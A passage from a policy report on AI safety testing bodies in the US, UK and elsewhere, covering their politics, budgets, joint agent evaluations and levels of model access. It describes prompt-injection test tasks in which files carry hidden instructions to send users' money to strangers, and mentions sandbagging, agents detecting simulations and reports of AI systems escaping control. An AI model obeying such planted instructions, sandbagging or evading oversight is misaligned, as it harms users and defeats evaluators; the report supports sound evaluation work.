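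Members of both parties objected. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security problems in Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the AI Action Plan had directed it to study them. He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

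The center has not stopped publishing altogether. NIST's list shows these items since the reported instruction:

- the assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2;
- a joint assessment with UK AISI, in July, of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot;
- an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August;
- guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of models;
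- draft guidance on measuring uplift, released on 24 November.

All three model assessments are of Chinese models. The White House may have silenced the center on American ones, but the list is weak evidence of this because CAISI also published no separate assessment of an American model in the year before June. The last published assessments of American models were joint tests with Britain in late 2024, when the center was still US AISI. Its reports on Chinese models do compare them with American rivals, so the public gets some information about both.

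The accounts could be consistent if the instruction covered only American models, or certain sensitive results, and allowed other work. The administration would have a plausible reason for such a rule, since publishing detailed cyber results while the NSA builds a secret benchmark would partly defeat the purpose of secrecy. That reason does not explain why findings about Chinese censorship would disappear, if Khanna's information is correct. In November the Associated Press wrote that the center had "stopped publishing its research", in a report ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Taken literally, this is wrong, since the assessment of GLM-5.3 came after June and NIST released the draft on uplift about two weeks after the AP report. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on that draft until 22 February 2027.

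### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around its deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final and said the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The official gave no details of its contents. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

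It is unclear whether the White House has since published the framework. In October Liu was still criticising the lack of public criteria for covered models and trusted partners, so at least that part was probably still secret. Some secrecy is easy to defend, because attackers could learn from the benchmark and companies need to protect their trade secrets. But a voluntary framework also contains ordinary rules, such as who may use a company's model during the 30 days and what happens to the data afterwards. Unless these rules are public, outsiders cannot tell what a company has agreed to when it says it is taking part.

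In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump separately asked leading companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The Associated Press reported that by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. CAISI would be an obvious choice for the job, as it already has staff who test models and agreements with developers.

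### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

At a lunch with technology leaders on 29 September, Trump said that he would rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" and that a document would make the change official. He thought "artificial" was inaccurate and called the technology "superior intelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the change as the subject of a September executive order.

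The new label may have had more to do with public opinion than with accuracy. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) described it as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to improve AI's image. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts called the government's use of the term more aspirational than accurate.

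By 30 September, NIST had already retitled its main AI page, which dates from 2017. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) now describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which added one letter to the old acronym.

The center's mandate stayed largely the same after the name change. The opening of NIST's current mission text matches the 2025 version except that "SI systems" replaces "AI systems", and the six duties are essentially the same. The center still works on ordinary commercial models, including Chinese ones that are not considered superintelligent. In practice, the new name mostly causes confusion. Someone reading about "SI-driven uplift" might reasonably think that NIST was planning for machines far smarter than people, when it means help from AI models in general. The center's pages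 still mix the two terms, with older material about "AI agents" under the new name.

### Leadership and the White House

Changes of leadership have probably disrupted the center more than its latest change of name. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall. Accounts of the replacement differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a department official as saying that the department had decided to go in another direction, and Mitchell's sources said this happened during Burns's onboarding. Khanna wrote that the administration ousted Burns four days into the job and that many people blamed its hostility to Anthropic.

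Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Khanna asked Lutnick in a letter why the White House had ousted Fall as well, although he wrote in the same letter that Fall had resigned. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but on 8 November Raman still held both jobs.

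CAISSI may not be able to protect its findings without a strong director. According to the Associated Press, two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center but said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks.

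Critics fear that the White House could alter or withhold the center's test results to please the technology industry. Others think closer contact with Trump could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support.

Both the hope and the fear are reasonable, and they resemble the arguments about UK AISI's move to the prime minister's office. The American arrangement is harder to judge because it is informal. Ministers announced the British institute's move, so Parliament knows whom to question about it. It is less clear whom Congress should question about CAISI, which is formally part of NIST. If the former officials are right, a senator who wants to know who held back a report might have to ask the White House.

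## Testing bodies in other countries and their joint network

Outside Britain and the United States, the testing bodies are organised differently from country to country. Singapore chose a university research centre, South Korea chose a state laboratory, and France and India each linked several institutions together.

| Body | Founded | Host | Main role | Runs its own tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
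| Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Hands-on testing | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | 2024 | ETRI, a state electronics laboratory | Hands-on testing | Yes |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | 2025 (announced) | Industry ministry | Hands-on testing | Yes, at first through other Australian researchers |
| Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation ministry | Coordinating and funding research | Mostly in joint exercises |
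| France's INESIA | 2025 | Existing state bodies | Coordinating laboratories | Yes, through its members |
| India's AI Safety Institute | 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | Coordinating universities | Mainly supports research |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | 2025 | An association of Chinese institutions | Coordination and contact with foreigners | Its members do |
| Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) | 2024 | IPA, a government technology agency | Writing guidance | Not as of April 2026 |
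| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Regulation | Yes |

### Testers and coordinators

Singapore's institute probably does more testing than any other body in the table. It uses Moonshot, Singapore's open-source evaluation software. Its published tests tend to cover everyday harms, such as an AI agent that helps with fraud or reveals a customer's bank details. Singapore also runs a yearly red-teaming contest for teams from several countries.

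South Korea's institute has compared models of different sizes and settings, most of them open-weight. It also works on multimodal red-teaming, or attacking a model with combined inputs such as text and pictures. On 8 and 9 October 2026, its staff presented this work at a first joint workshop with their Japanese counterparts, which drew 30 people (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*).

Australia's institute is the closest in form to Britain's, because it also sits inside a ministry. Australian researchers were running cyber tests with other governments months before ministers announced the institute in November 2025. A country evidently doesn't need an institute to take part in this work, although it may need one to keep staff.

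France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, brings together existing bodies without creating a new legal one. They include the cyber security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory LNE. Canada's institute also coordinates more than it tests. India has gone further toward coordination, with a central office and partner universities that work on subjects such as bias and the detection of faked video.

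China's counterpart is a loose association of universities, state institutes and laboratories. It has mostly represented Chinese researchers internationally, while members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do the testing. It is unclear how much the association directs them.

### Japan's guides and its plan to test

In an April 2026 plan, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) concluded that the country's institute, J-AISI, had neither the people nor the equipment to build evaluation tools or test models itself. The institute therefore mainly wrote safety guides for companies, and it had not looked for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions in AI systems.

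One of the guides lists what a company should check when it evaluates an AI system, and another explains red-teaming, with detailed procedures from a trial on a prototype. In September 2025 the institute also released a free testing tool with its source code and data, according to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). But Japan's Cabinet Office says the institute published under its own name an automated testing tool built by contractors such as the electronics company NEC, and a dataset from the National Institute of Informatics.

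J-AISI (2026) lists 12 ministries and agencies and five technical organisations that take part in its work, with a secretariat inside one of the five. The institute calls itself a "virtual organization" and admits that its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

Japan wants its testing institute to be more like Britain's. In December 2025 Sanae Takaichi, the prime minister, told ministers to aim for 200 staff, "on a par with Britain", although the Cabinet Office's roadmap provides for only 100 by the 2028 financial year. The institute is to build a test environment first, then test whether new frontier models could be misused, including to help with chemical and biological weapons. It would start with companies that have signed cooperation agreements with it. Anthropic signed one in October 2025, but the main terms cover sharing methods, building tools and exchanging views,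 and do not promise early access to models.

The change appears to have begun. In March 2026, none of the institute's six teams had "evaluation" in its name. By July, J-AISI had three teams, including one for evaluation and research.

### Who followed Britain

Japan's Cabinet Office sorts the other countries into three groups. Britain and the United States build testing expertise inside government. The EU, with France, shapes the market through law. Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source software and researchers to get safer methods into use. Japan hopes to combine the strengths of all three approaches. Companies and laboratories would write the tests, and the government would be able to run them.

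This grouping is useful for seeing which countries copied Britain, but it puts France in the wrong group. France's INESIA enforces nothing and works more like the Canadian institute than the EU AI Office. The third group also includes institutes that work differently, since Singapore and South Korea run many tests of their own, while Canada mostly funds and analyses tests.

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the office has a legal power to test them that none of the institutes in this section has. It also does technical work alongside the institutes, and in 2025 it ran the same cyber tests as Britain and Australia.

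### The Network

The US commerce and state departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The Network has ten members: Britain, the United States, Kenya and all those listed in the table above except India and China. Although India is not a member, the Network met there in February 2026. China proposed a separate international AI organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai, in July 2025.

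In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the members changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Another, simpler reason was probably that a focus on measurement made it easier for an American administration that disliked the word "safety" to stay in the group. Britain and the United States had both removed the word from the names of their own institutes that year.

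### The joint tests of agents in nine languages

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. The first was a small pilot for the San Francisco meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's open-weight models. In the second, members tested models in conversation in several languages. The third and largest, published in July 2025, covered agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that nine members took part. The United States was the only member that did not, although the cyber testers used software from the US center.

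Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers collected 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and Kenya contributed ten new ones on fraud. Members then translated the tasks and the agents' simulated tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore ran every task once in each language on two models, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B).

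The tasks were of three types:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake identity. The agent passes if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it does the job and ignores the instruction.
- The user asks for something harmless but risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or asks what to do.

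Two other models judged each attempt, and people who knew the language judged it separately. According to the human judges, Model A passed 46% of the time on average and Model B 23%. The best result for any language was about 57%. In the earlier exercise on conversation, the best results were about 99%.

Agents may be far less safe than chatbots, but the gap between 57% and 99% is only a rough guide to the difference. The agents' pass rate reflects skill as well as safety. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task, and in the third type of task it also failed if it could not use its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong because the agent could not carry them out. The two exercises also used different models and covered different subjects.

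The results by language are hard to interpret. Overall, the models were slightly safer in English, but only because of Model A. Model B did better in French (35%) than in English (24%). With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, and the test was run only once.

The Canadian team's work on Farsi shows why testing in a language needs people who speak it. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. After reading the transcripts, the team thought this was simply because the models were worse at following Farsi instructions, including malicious ones. Agents that started a harmful task often finished it in English but got only halfway in Farsi. The team therefore expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it, although pass rates alone would suggest that Farsi is the safer language.

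The judge models were not good enough to replace people. One model's verdicts differed from the human ones in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case, a judge identified that an agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal.

Seah and colleagues drew several practical lessons:

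- Testers should agree beforehand on borderline tasks. People disagreed, for example, on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.
- Simulated tools should behave like real ones. A fake GitHub search did not accept ordinary GitHub commands, and some agents realised that they were in a simulation.
- If a translator changes a name in a task, somebody has to change it in the tools as well, or the agent fails for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.
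- Testers should report each type of task separately, because a single pass rate hides too much.

### The cyber half

Britain led the other half of the exercise, on cyberattacks, which was meant more to study the tests than the models. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on two public sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79), in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. The testers gave the agent ten attempts at each task and then changed one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

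Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and ten attempts gave hardly more certainty than five. The choice of puzzle set mattered most, because Cybench was far harder.

The testers also varied how much text an agent could process, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Of the two models, Model E used up its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench. Doubling the limit helped it solve almost no more tasks, because it had mostly been repeating itself. Model F tended to abandon tasks early.

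Contrary to this finding, UK AISI reported in 2026 that higher computing limits change the measured ability of newer agents. Seah and colleagues had allowed for this possibility and advised testers to find, before each full evaluation, the point at which more tokens stop helping.

Faults in the tests were common. A keyword search found signs of technical trouble, such as missing files or lost connections, in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open ("encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py"), which caused four failures in ten attempts. A tester who looked only at the scores would have blamed the model for those failures.

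The report's closing recommendations name the wrong model in one finding. They say that Model F got worse when the testers raised the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. According to the statistical analysis, it was Model E that got worse, and the detailed results support this. The mistake is not very surprising in a report with some 70 contributors from nine members, but it will mislead anyone who reads only the recommendations.

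### Agreed practice and open questions

In February 2026 the Network published eight points on which its members agree, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose settings that fit the purpose, either a model's best performance or its ordinary use;
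- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them;
- give the uncertainty and make the test conditions realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

These are unlikely to draw objections, but members had not agreed on five other questions: whether each test needs a theory of how an ability would lead to real harm, what to test first when money is short, how much to publish, how strict report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presents the list more narrowly, as practices for automated evaluations.

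Members then divided up some of the questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's INESIA advised evaluators with few resources to start with the decision a test will inform, and to run a cheap version first. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems in realistic conditions. Canada argued for sharing as much as possible except details that would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. The EU AI Office's safety unit also contributed to the series, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, the Canadian institute's parent ministry.

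The Network (NAAIMES) finished its first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when it met in Seoul in July. The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can mark. It usefully advises them to mark every model's answers in the same way but to prompt models differently where necessary, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do. It also recommends comparing automatic marks with human ones on a sample, which the third joint exercise had shown to be necessary.

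But the guide leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, most issues specific to testing agents, and how to interpret results. These are the harder parts of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, and the ones a new institute would most need help with. The members plan to work on agents next.

### The International AI Safety Report and agreements between countries

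The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, reviews existing research on advanced AI and its risks but does no testing of its own. The interim version of May 2024 also set out where experts disagreed. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before an international AI summit. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, suggested that the Network could lend technical skill and speed to projects like the report, and gain legitimacy from those projects' wider membership.

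Countries also make agreements in pairs. Under Britain's April 2024 agreement with the United States, the two institutes planned to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. Britain's agreement of 25 May 2026 with the Australian institute is more modest and covers good evaluation practice and the sharing of research findings. On 30 June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on working together to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI. The statement gives Germany, which the EU represents in the Network, a direct link to the largest testing body in Europe.

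### Are there too many institutes?

There is a reasonable case that there are too many of these institutes. Very few people know how to test a frontier model well, and each new institute needs some of them. Several countries have written guides that cover much the same ground, and Britain, Singapore and Japan each have their own testing software. Japan spent two years on an institute that its own government then found unable to test models. A tenth small team working on chemical weapons or cyberattacks probably adds little to what Britain and the United States already do, particularly if it has no access to secret information or unreleased models.

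The joint exercises are the best answer to this. A team in London could have run the Farsi tests, but it might well have misread the results without Farsi speakers who also understood the models. Kenya's fraud tasks are another example, since a government knows which frauds its citizens encounter. The three teams that ran the cyber tests varied different settings, so they mostly divided the work instead of repeating it. The Network can prevent much duplication this way, but it has gaps. For example, members tested Hindi and Telugu without India's institute, which would have been the obvious partner.

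The argument that more institutes mean more independent checks is weaker at present. Australia, Japan and South Korea did usefully check Singapore's human verdicts in English. But checking a company's claims about an unreleased model requires access to that model, and even Britain's access is not guaranteed. In October 2026 its AI minister confirmed that Britain would keep early access to the latest models, after reports that the White House had restricted it, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. If Britain lost access, a capable institute elsewhere would help only if the companies or the US government let it see the models.

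## Budgets, staff and computing power

Britain puts several times as much money into its testing body as the United States does, although American companies make most of the leading models. The exact gap is hard to measure because governments announce funding in different forms, such as a lump sum, a multi-year total or a one-year ceiling. Nearly all the public figures are also for money promised or set aside, which can differ from what the testers spend.

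| Body | Measure | Figure | Year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Money | £100 million | 2023 | Announced for the Taskforce, partly for other work |
| UK AISI | Money | £240 million (average £60 million a year) | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Set aside |
| UK AISI | Money | £120 million more | October 2026 | Announced |
| UK AISI | Technical staff | Over 100 | 2025–26 | In post |
| UK AISI | Computing | Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at Bristol | 2025 | Running |
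| US center | Money | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriated |
| US center | Computing | Facilities of the national laboratories | 2024 | Promised by partner agencies |
| Canadian institute | Money | C$50 million over five years | 2024 | Announced |
| J-AISI (Japan) | Staff of all kinds | 100 | By fiscal 2028 | Planned |
| EU AI Office | Staff of all kinds | More than 140 | 2024 | Planned |

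The European number is the least comparable, since the AI Office enforces a law and needs lawyers and economists as well as testers.

### The British money

Sunak's first £100 million was a single sum with no yearly rate, and his later promise to keep funding at the 2024–25 level was conditional. The 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the science ministry that housed the institute until July, gives a firmer figure of £240 million, set aside for the institute from the ministry's research budget for the four years to March 2030 (DSIT, 2026).

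The institute's actual spending is harder to find. DSIT breaks down its £15.5 billion of spending in 2025–26 by main area but does not list the institute separately. Spending can also differ a lot from plans. That year, DSIT's AI group spent £21.3 million less than planned because of a supercomputer project, a difference equal to more than a third of the institute's average yearly allocation.

In October 2026 John Healey, the chancellor, announced another £120 million for the institute's testing and research (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It is unclear how many years the money is meant to cover. If it covers the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's budget will average about £100 million a year.

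The budget increase coincides with a reorganisation. When Burnham abolished the science ministry, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, said that any such change takes 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models". He asked ministers to make sure the institute kept its momentum, Computer Weekly reported.

### The American money

The US Congress sets agency budgets each year. For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, it gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. Of that, $10 million was for the center, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members urged colleagues to fund NIST's AI work in full.

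Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the instructions that accompany the law as giving "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work but "up to" $10 million to the center. NIST could therefore follow the instructions and still give the center less than $10 million.

The administration requested $831.9 million for NIST's budget in fiscal 2026, a cut of about $628 million (NIST, 2025), but Congress provided more than twice the request. The center already had $10 million a year in mid-2025, before Trump's AI Action Plan gave it more work. Congress protected that funding but added no money for the new duties.

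Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has said the center probably needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). His bill would authorise only $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, and the House science committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte presumably thought a smaller sum had a better chance of passing. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress would still have to provide the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending.

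Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. The House bill would give NIST's research $725 million, $4 million less than the administration requested (House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies summary*). Senators have proposed $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, but their summary includes no figure for the center (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Agencies are working under a temporary funding law that expires on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

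### Is the American budget a tenth of the British one?

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo that proposes a much larger American center, puts the current center's budget at "roughly one-tenth" of UK AISI's. For Britain, the memo lists the initial £100 million, which it converts to about $125 million. That sum is a poor basis for the comparison because it was not a yearly budget and the Taskforce did not plan to spend all of it on testing.

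A better comparison uses the current British settlement. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, published by Hürriyet Daily News in October 2026, converted £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £60 million a year is about $80 million, and the American $10 million is one-eighth of that. The Associated Press also gave one-eighth in the November report carried by ABC News. By this measure, the memo slightly exaggerates the gap, although the settlement covers later years than the memo does.

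The gap may soon be wider than claimed in the memo. If the new British funding raises the average to £100 million a year, the center's $10 million will be about one-thirteenth of the British figure. The $20 million in Obernolte's bill would be about one-seventh.

None of these ratios compares budgets for exactly the same work. The center can draw on the rest of NIST, whose $55 million for AI is about two-thirds of the British average, and on experts from other agencies. The British sum may also have to cover grants to outside researchers. But much of NIST's AI money pays for general measurement research, so Britain still clearly has more money for testing frontier models.

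### Pay and recruitment

UK AISI pays less than the companies it recruits from, but it can pay more than an ordinary civil service team. In a 2025 advert, it placed a technical research role outside the government's pay framework for digital staff because the work required deep expertise in frontier AI. A 2026 advert, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500 a year. For a non-technical strategy role, the institute offered £54,415 plus a pension contribution of £15,764, or 29% of salary. The pension probably matters less to a researcher who plans to stay for two years.

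Salaries can account for only part of the institute's budget. Paying 100 technical staff the top of the director's salary range would cost £16.25 million a year before pensions and taxes, about a quarter of the institute's average yearly allocation. The rest has to cover other staff, computing, outside contracts and research.

Slow hiring was almost as big a problem as pay. AI companies usually take a candidate from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The British civil service normally has to hire on merit through fair and open competition, which takes much longer. But a 2010 law lets the Commission, which regulates this hiring, make exceptions when the service needs them.

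In 2024 the institute asked the Commission for help, and the two tried a method called "Class Approvals". The Commission approved a type of role and the recruitment process for it, which included several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute could then hire a small number of people within those limits. It reported back regularly, and the Commission monitored the results. The Commission later raised the number of exceptions the ministry could use, and has since offered the same method to other organisations.

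Managers could hire people they already know, especially in a field as small as AI safety. The interviews and monitoring reduce this risk, and the Civil Service Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at senior grades. But the Commission helped design the scheme, and its account includes no figures for how many people the institute hired or how long they stayed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's favourable view of the institute's recruitment relies partly on that account, so the two sources are not fully independent.

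The AI Security Institute also recruits from abroad. It says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules. This matters a lot because many of the best candidates in the field are not British.

These hiring methods make turnover likely. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* explains that exceptions are for a limited time. Secondments, which brought some early recruits to the Taskforce, also end. A short contract may attract a researcher who would never join the civil service permanently, but the institute then has to replace that person soon after they learn how to test models for a government.

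The American center has lost staff as well as directors, according to ABC News. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends powers similar to Britain's, including direct hiring, which skips parts of the usual competition, and jobs in the "excepted service", which has its own hiring rules. The memo also suggests special pay scales for senior scientists and bonuses for staying. Such powers would be of limited use on $10 million a year, because the center would still need money for salaries.

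### What a test costs

The computing a tester needs depends on how it accesses the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the tester sends it tasks over the internet and normally pays by the token. An open-weight model has to run on chips that the tester owns or rents. The same applies if a company hands over the trained parameters of a secret model, but the tester also has to protect them from theft.

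The bill for testing a model on a company's servers is the number of tasks, times the attempts at each task, times the tokens per attempt, times the price per token. The Network's joint cyber exercise gives realistic numbers for the first three. Its testers used the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt reached the limit, the agent would use a billion tokens in total.

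At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the test would cost $10,000, or up to $100,000 with a limit ten times higher. Real prices vary between models and usually differ for text the model reads and text it writes.

The increase is smaller if some attempts end early. The last column of the table assumes that half the attempts stop at 1 million tokens, because the agent has solved the puzzle or given up, and that the other half reach the limit.

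| Token limit per attempt | Cost if every attempt reaches the limit | Cost if half stop early |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 25 million | $100,000 | $52,000 |

$100,000 is a small sum for a government, but a testing body has to cover several subjects and many models. Running five sets of tests of this size on ten models at the higher limit could cost $5 million, which is half the American center's yearly budget and about 6% of the British average. A poorly funded body may therefore keep its limits low and underestimate what newer agents can do.

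Staff time adds to the cost, because testers also have to read transcripts. At half an hour each, reading the 400 transcripts from this test would take 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's work. Software can do some of the reading, but somebody still has to check the software.

AI companies could pay for the tokens used in testing. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new British AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work on detecting biological threats, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than the £120 million that Healey added to UK AISI's budget. Credits would let a testing body do much more with its budget, but would also make it more dependent on the companies whose models it tests.

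### Can public bodies keep up?

People who think a body with $10 million or $100 million can keep up with companies that spend many billions on AI usually argue that testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites an estimate that a cluster for evaluating frontier models would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 405B model, and xAI's Colossus data center had 200,000. A 512-chip cluster would have about 3% as many chips as Meta used and less than 0.3% as many as Colossus.

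I think this reply is mostly right about chips, though the estimate is from 2025 or earlier and longer tests need more of them.

Security is a bigger expense. According to the memo, hosting secret models safely would require a facility that could withstand attacks by hostile states, and no existing data center is secure enough. The whole proposed center would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, many times the present center's funding.

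The reply is weaker on staff. A company needs far more chips than its testers do, but both compete for the same small group of researchers, and expertise cannot be bought in small fractions as computing power can. Britain's public body has still built a large team, at a cost that most rich countries could afford. The American center proposed in the memo would have 80 to 150 technical staff, roughly the size of Britain's current team.

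## How governments get access to unreleased models

The access a company gives a testing body can range from ordinary prompts and answers to a full view of the model's inner workings. British and American testers get access through voluntary agreements with the companies. In September 2026, Britain found that its access also depended on the White House.

### What a tester can get

| Access | What a tester can establish | What the tester can still miss |
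|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and answers | How the model and its safeguards behave for users | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| A version with fewer or no safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Abilities that need a cleverer prompt |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model could not do a task, refused it or held back | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
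| Token probabilities and permission to retrain | How likely rare answers are, and which abilities retraining brings out | Behaviour that only shows inside the model |
| A full view of the internals, or the weights | Signs of hidden abilities or behaviour | Whatever nobody yet knows how to interpret |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With *black-box* access, testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, though these may include its reasoning or come from a version without safeguards. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and *white-box* access gives a full view.

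If a tester asks a model how to make a nerve agent and the model refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards worked against that prompt, but not whether the model could give a correct answer without them. To find out, the tester needs a *helpful-only* version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and may also need the developer to turn off the filters that check prompts and answers. If the helpful-only version gives a usable recipe, only the safeguards keep the public from getting that recipe from the model, and the tester knows to examine them closely.

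A model's written reasoning helps testers understand why it failed. When an agent gives up on a hacking task, its reasoning may show that it did not know how to continue, decided to refuse, or did badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI gave several outside testers direct access to its models' reasoning because some sandbagging might not be visible any other way.

Access to token probabilities helps testers measure rare behaviour. A model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If a model produces a certain dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.999^500). A tester who can read the probabilities can write the answer out and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get the figure of one in 1,000, even if the model never produces the answer during testing.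 This works only for wordings that the tester thinks of in advance, but it takes much less computation than asking thousands of times.

Retraining a model on the tester's own examples (*fine-tuning*) can reveal abilities that its safety training had hidden. This gives testers a better idea of the worst the model could do, which matters most for models that customers will be able to retrain. With white-box access, testers can also examine the model's internal calculations, for example to look for patterns associated with lying, and search systematically for attacks that get past the safeguards.

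A company can give testers white-box access without handing over the weights (the trained parameters). It can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers examine the model through special software, or invite testers to its offices. Testers can already get the weights of an open-weight model, so the American center could examine GLM-5.2 more closely than an American model that its developer offers only through an interface.

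Charnock and colleagues also count information and time as part of access. Testers who know what the training data contained, or how the company ran its own tests, can better judge where to look. Companies often share less than this. For example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was useful, but METR would have learned more from seeing the results.

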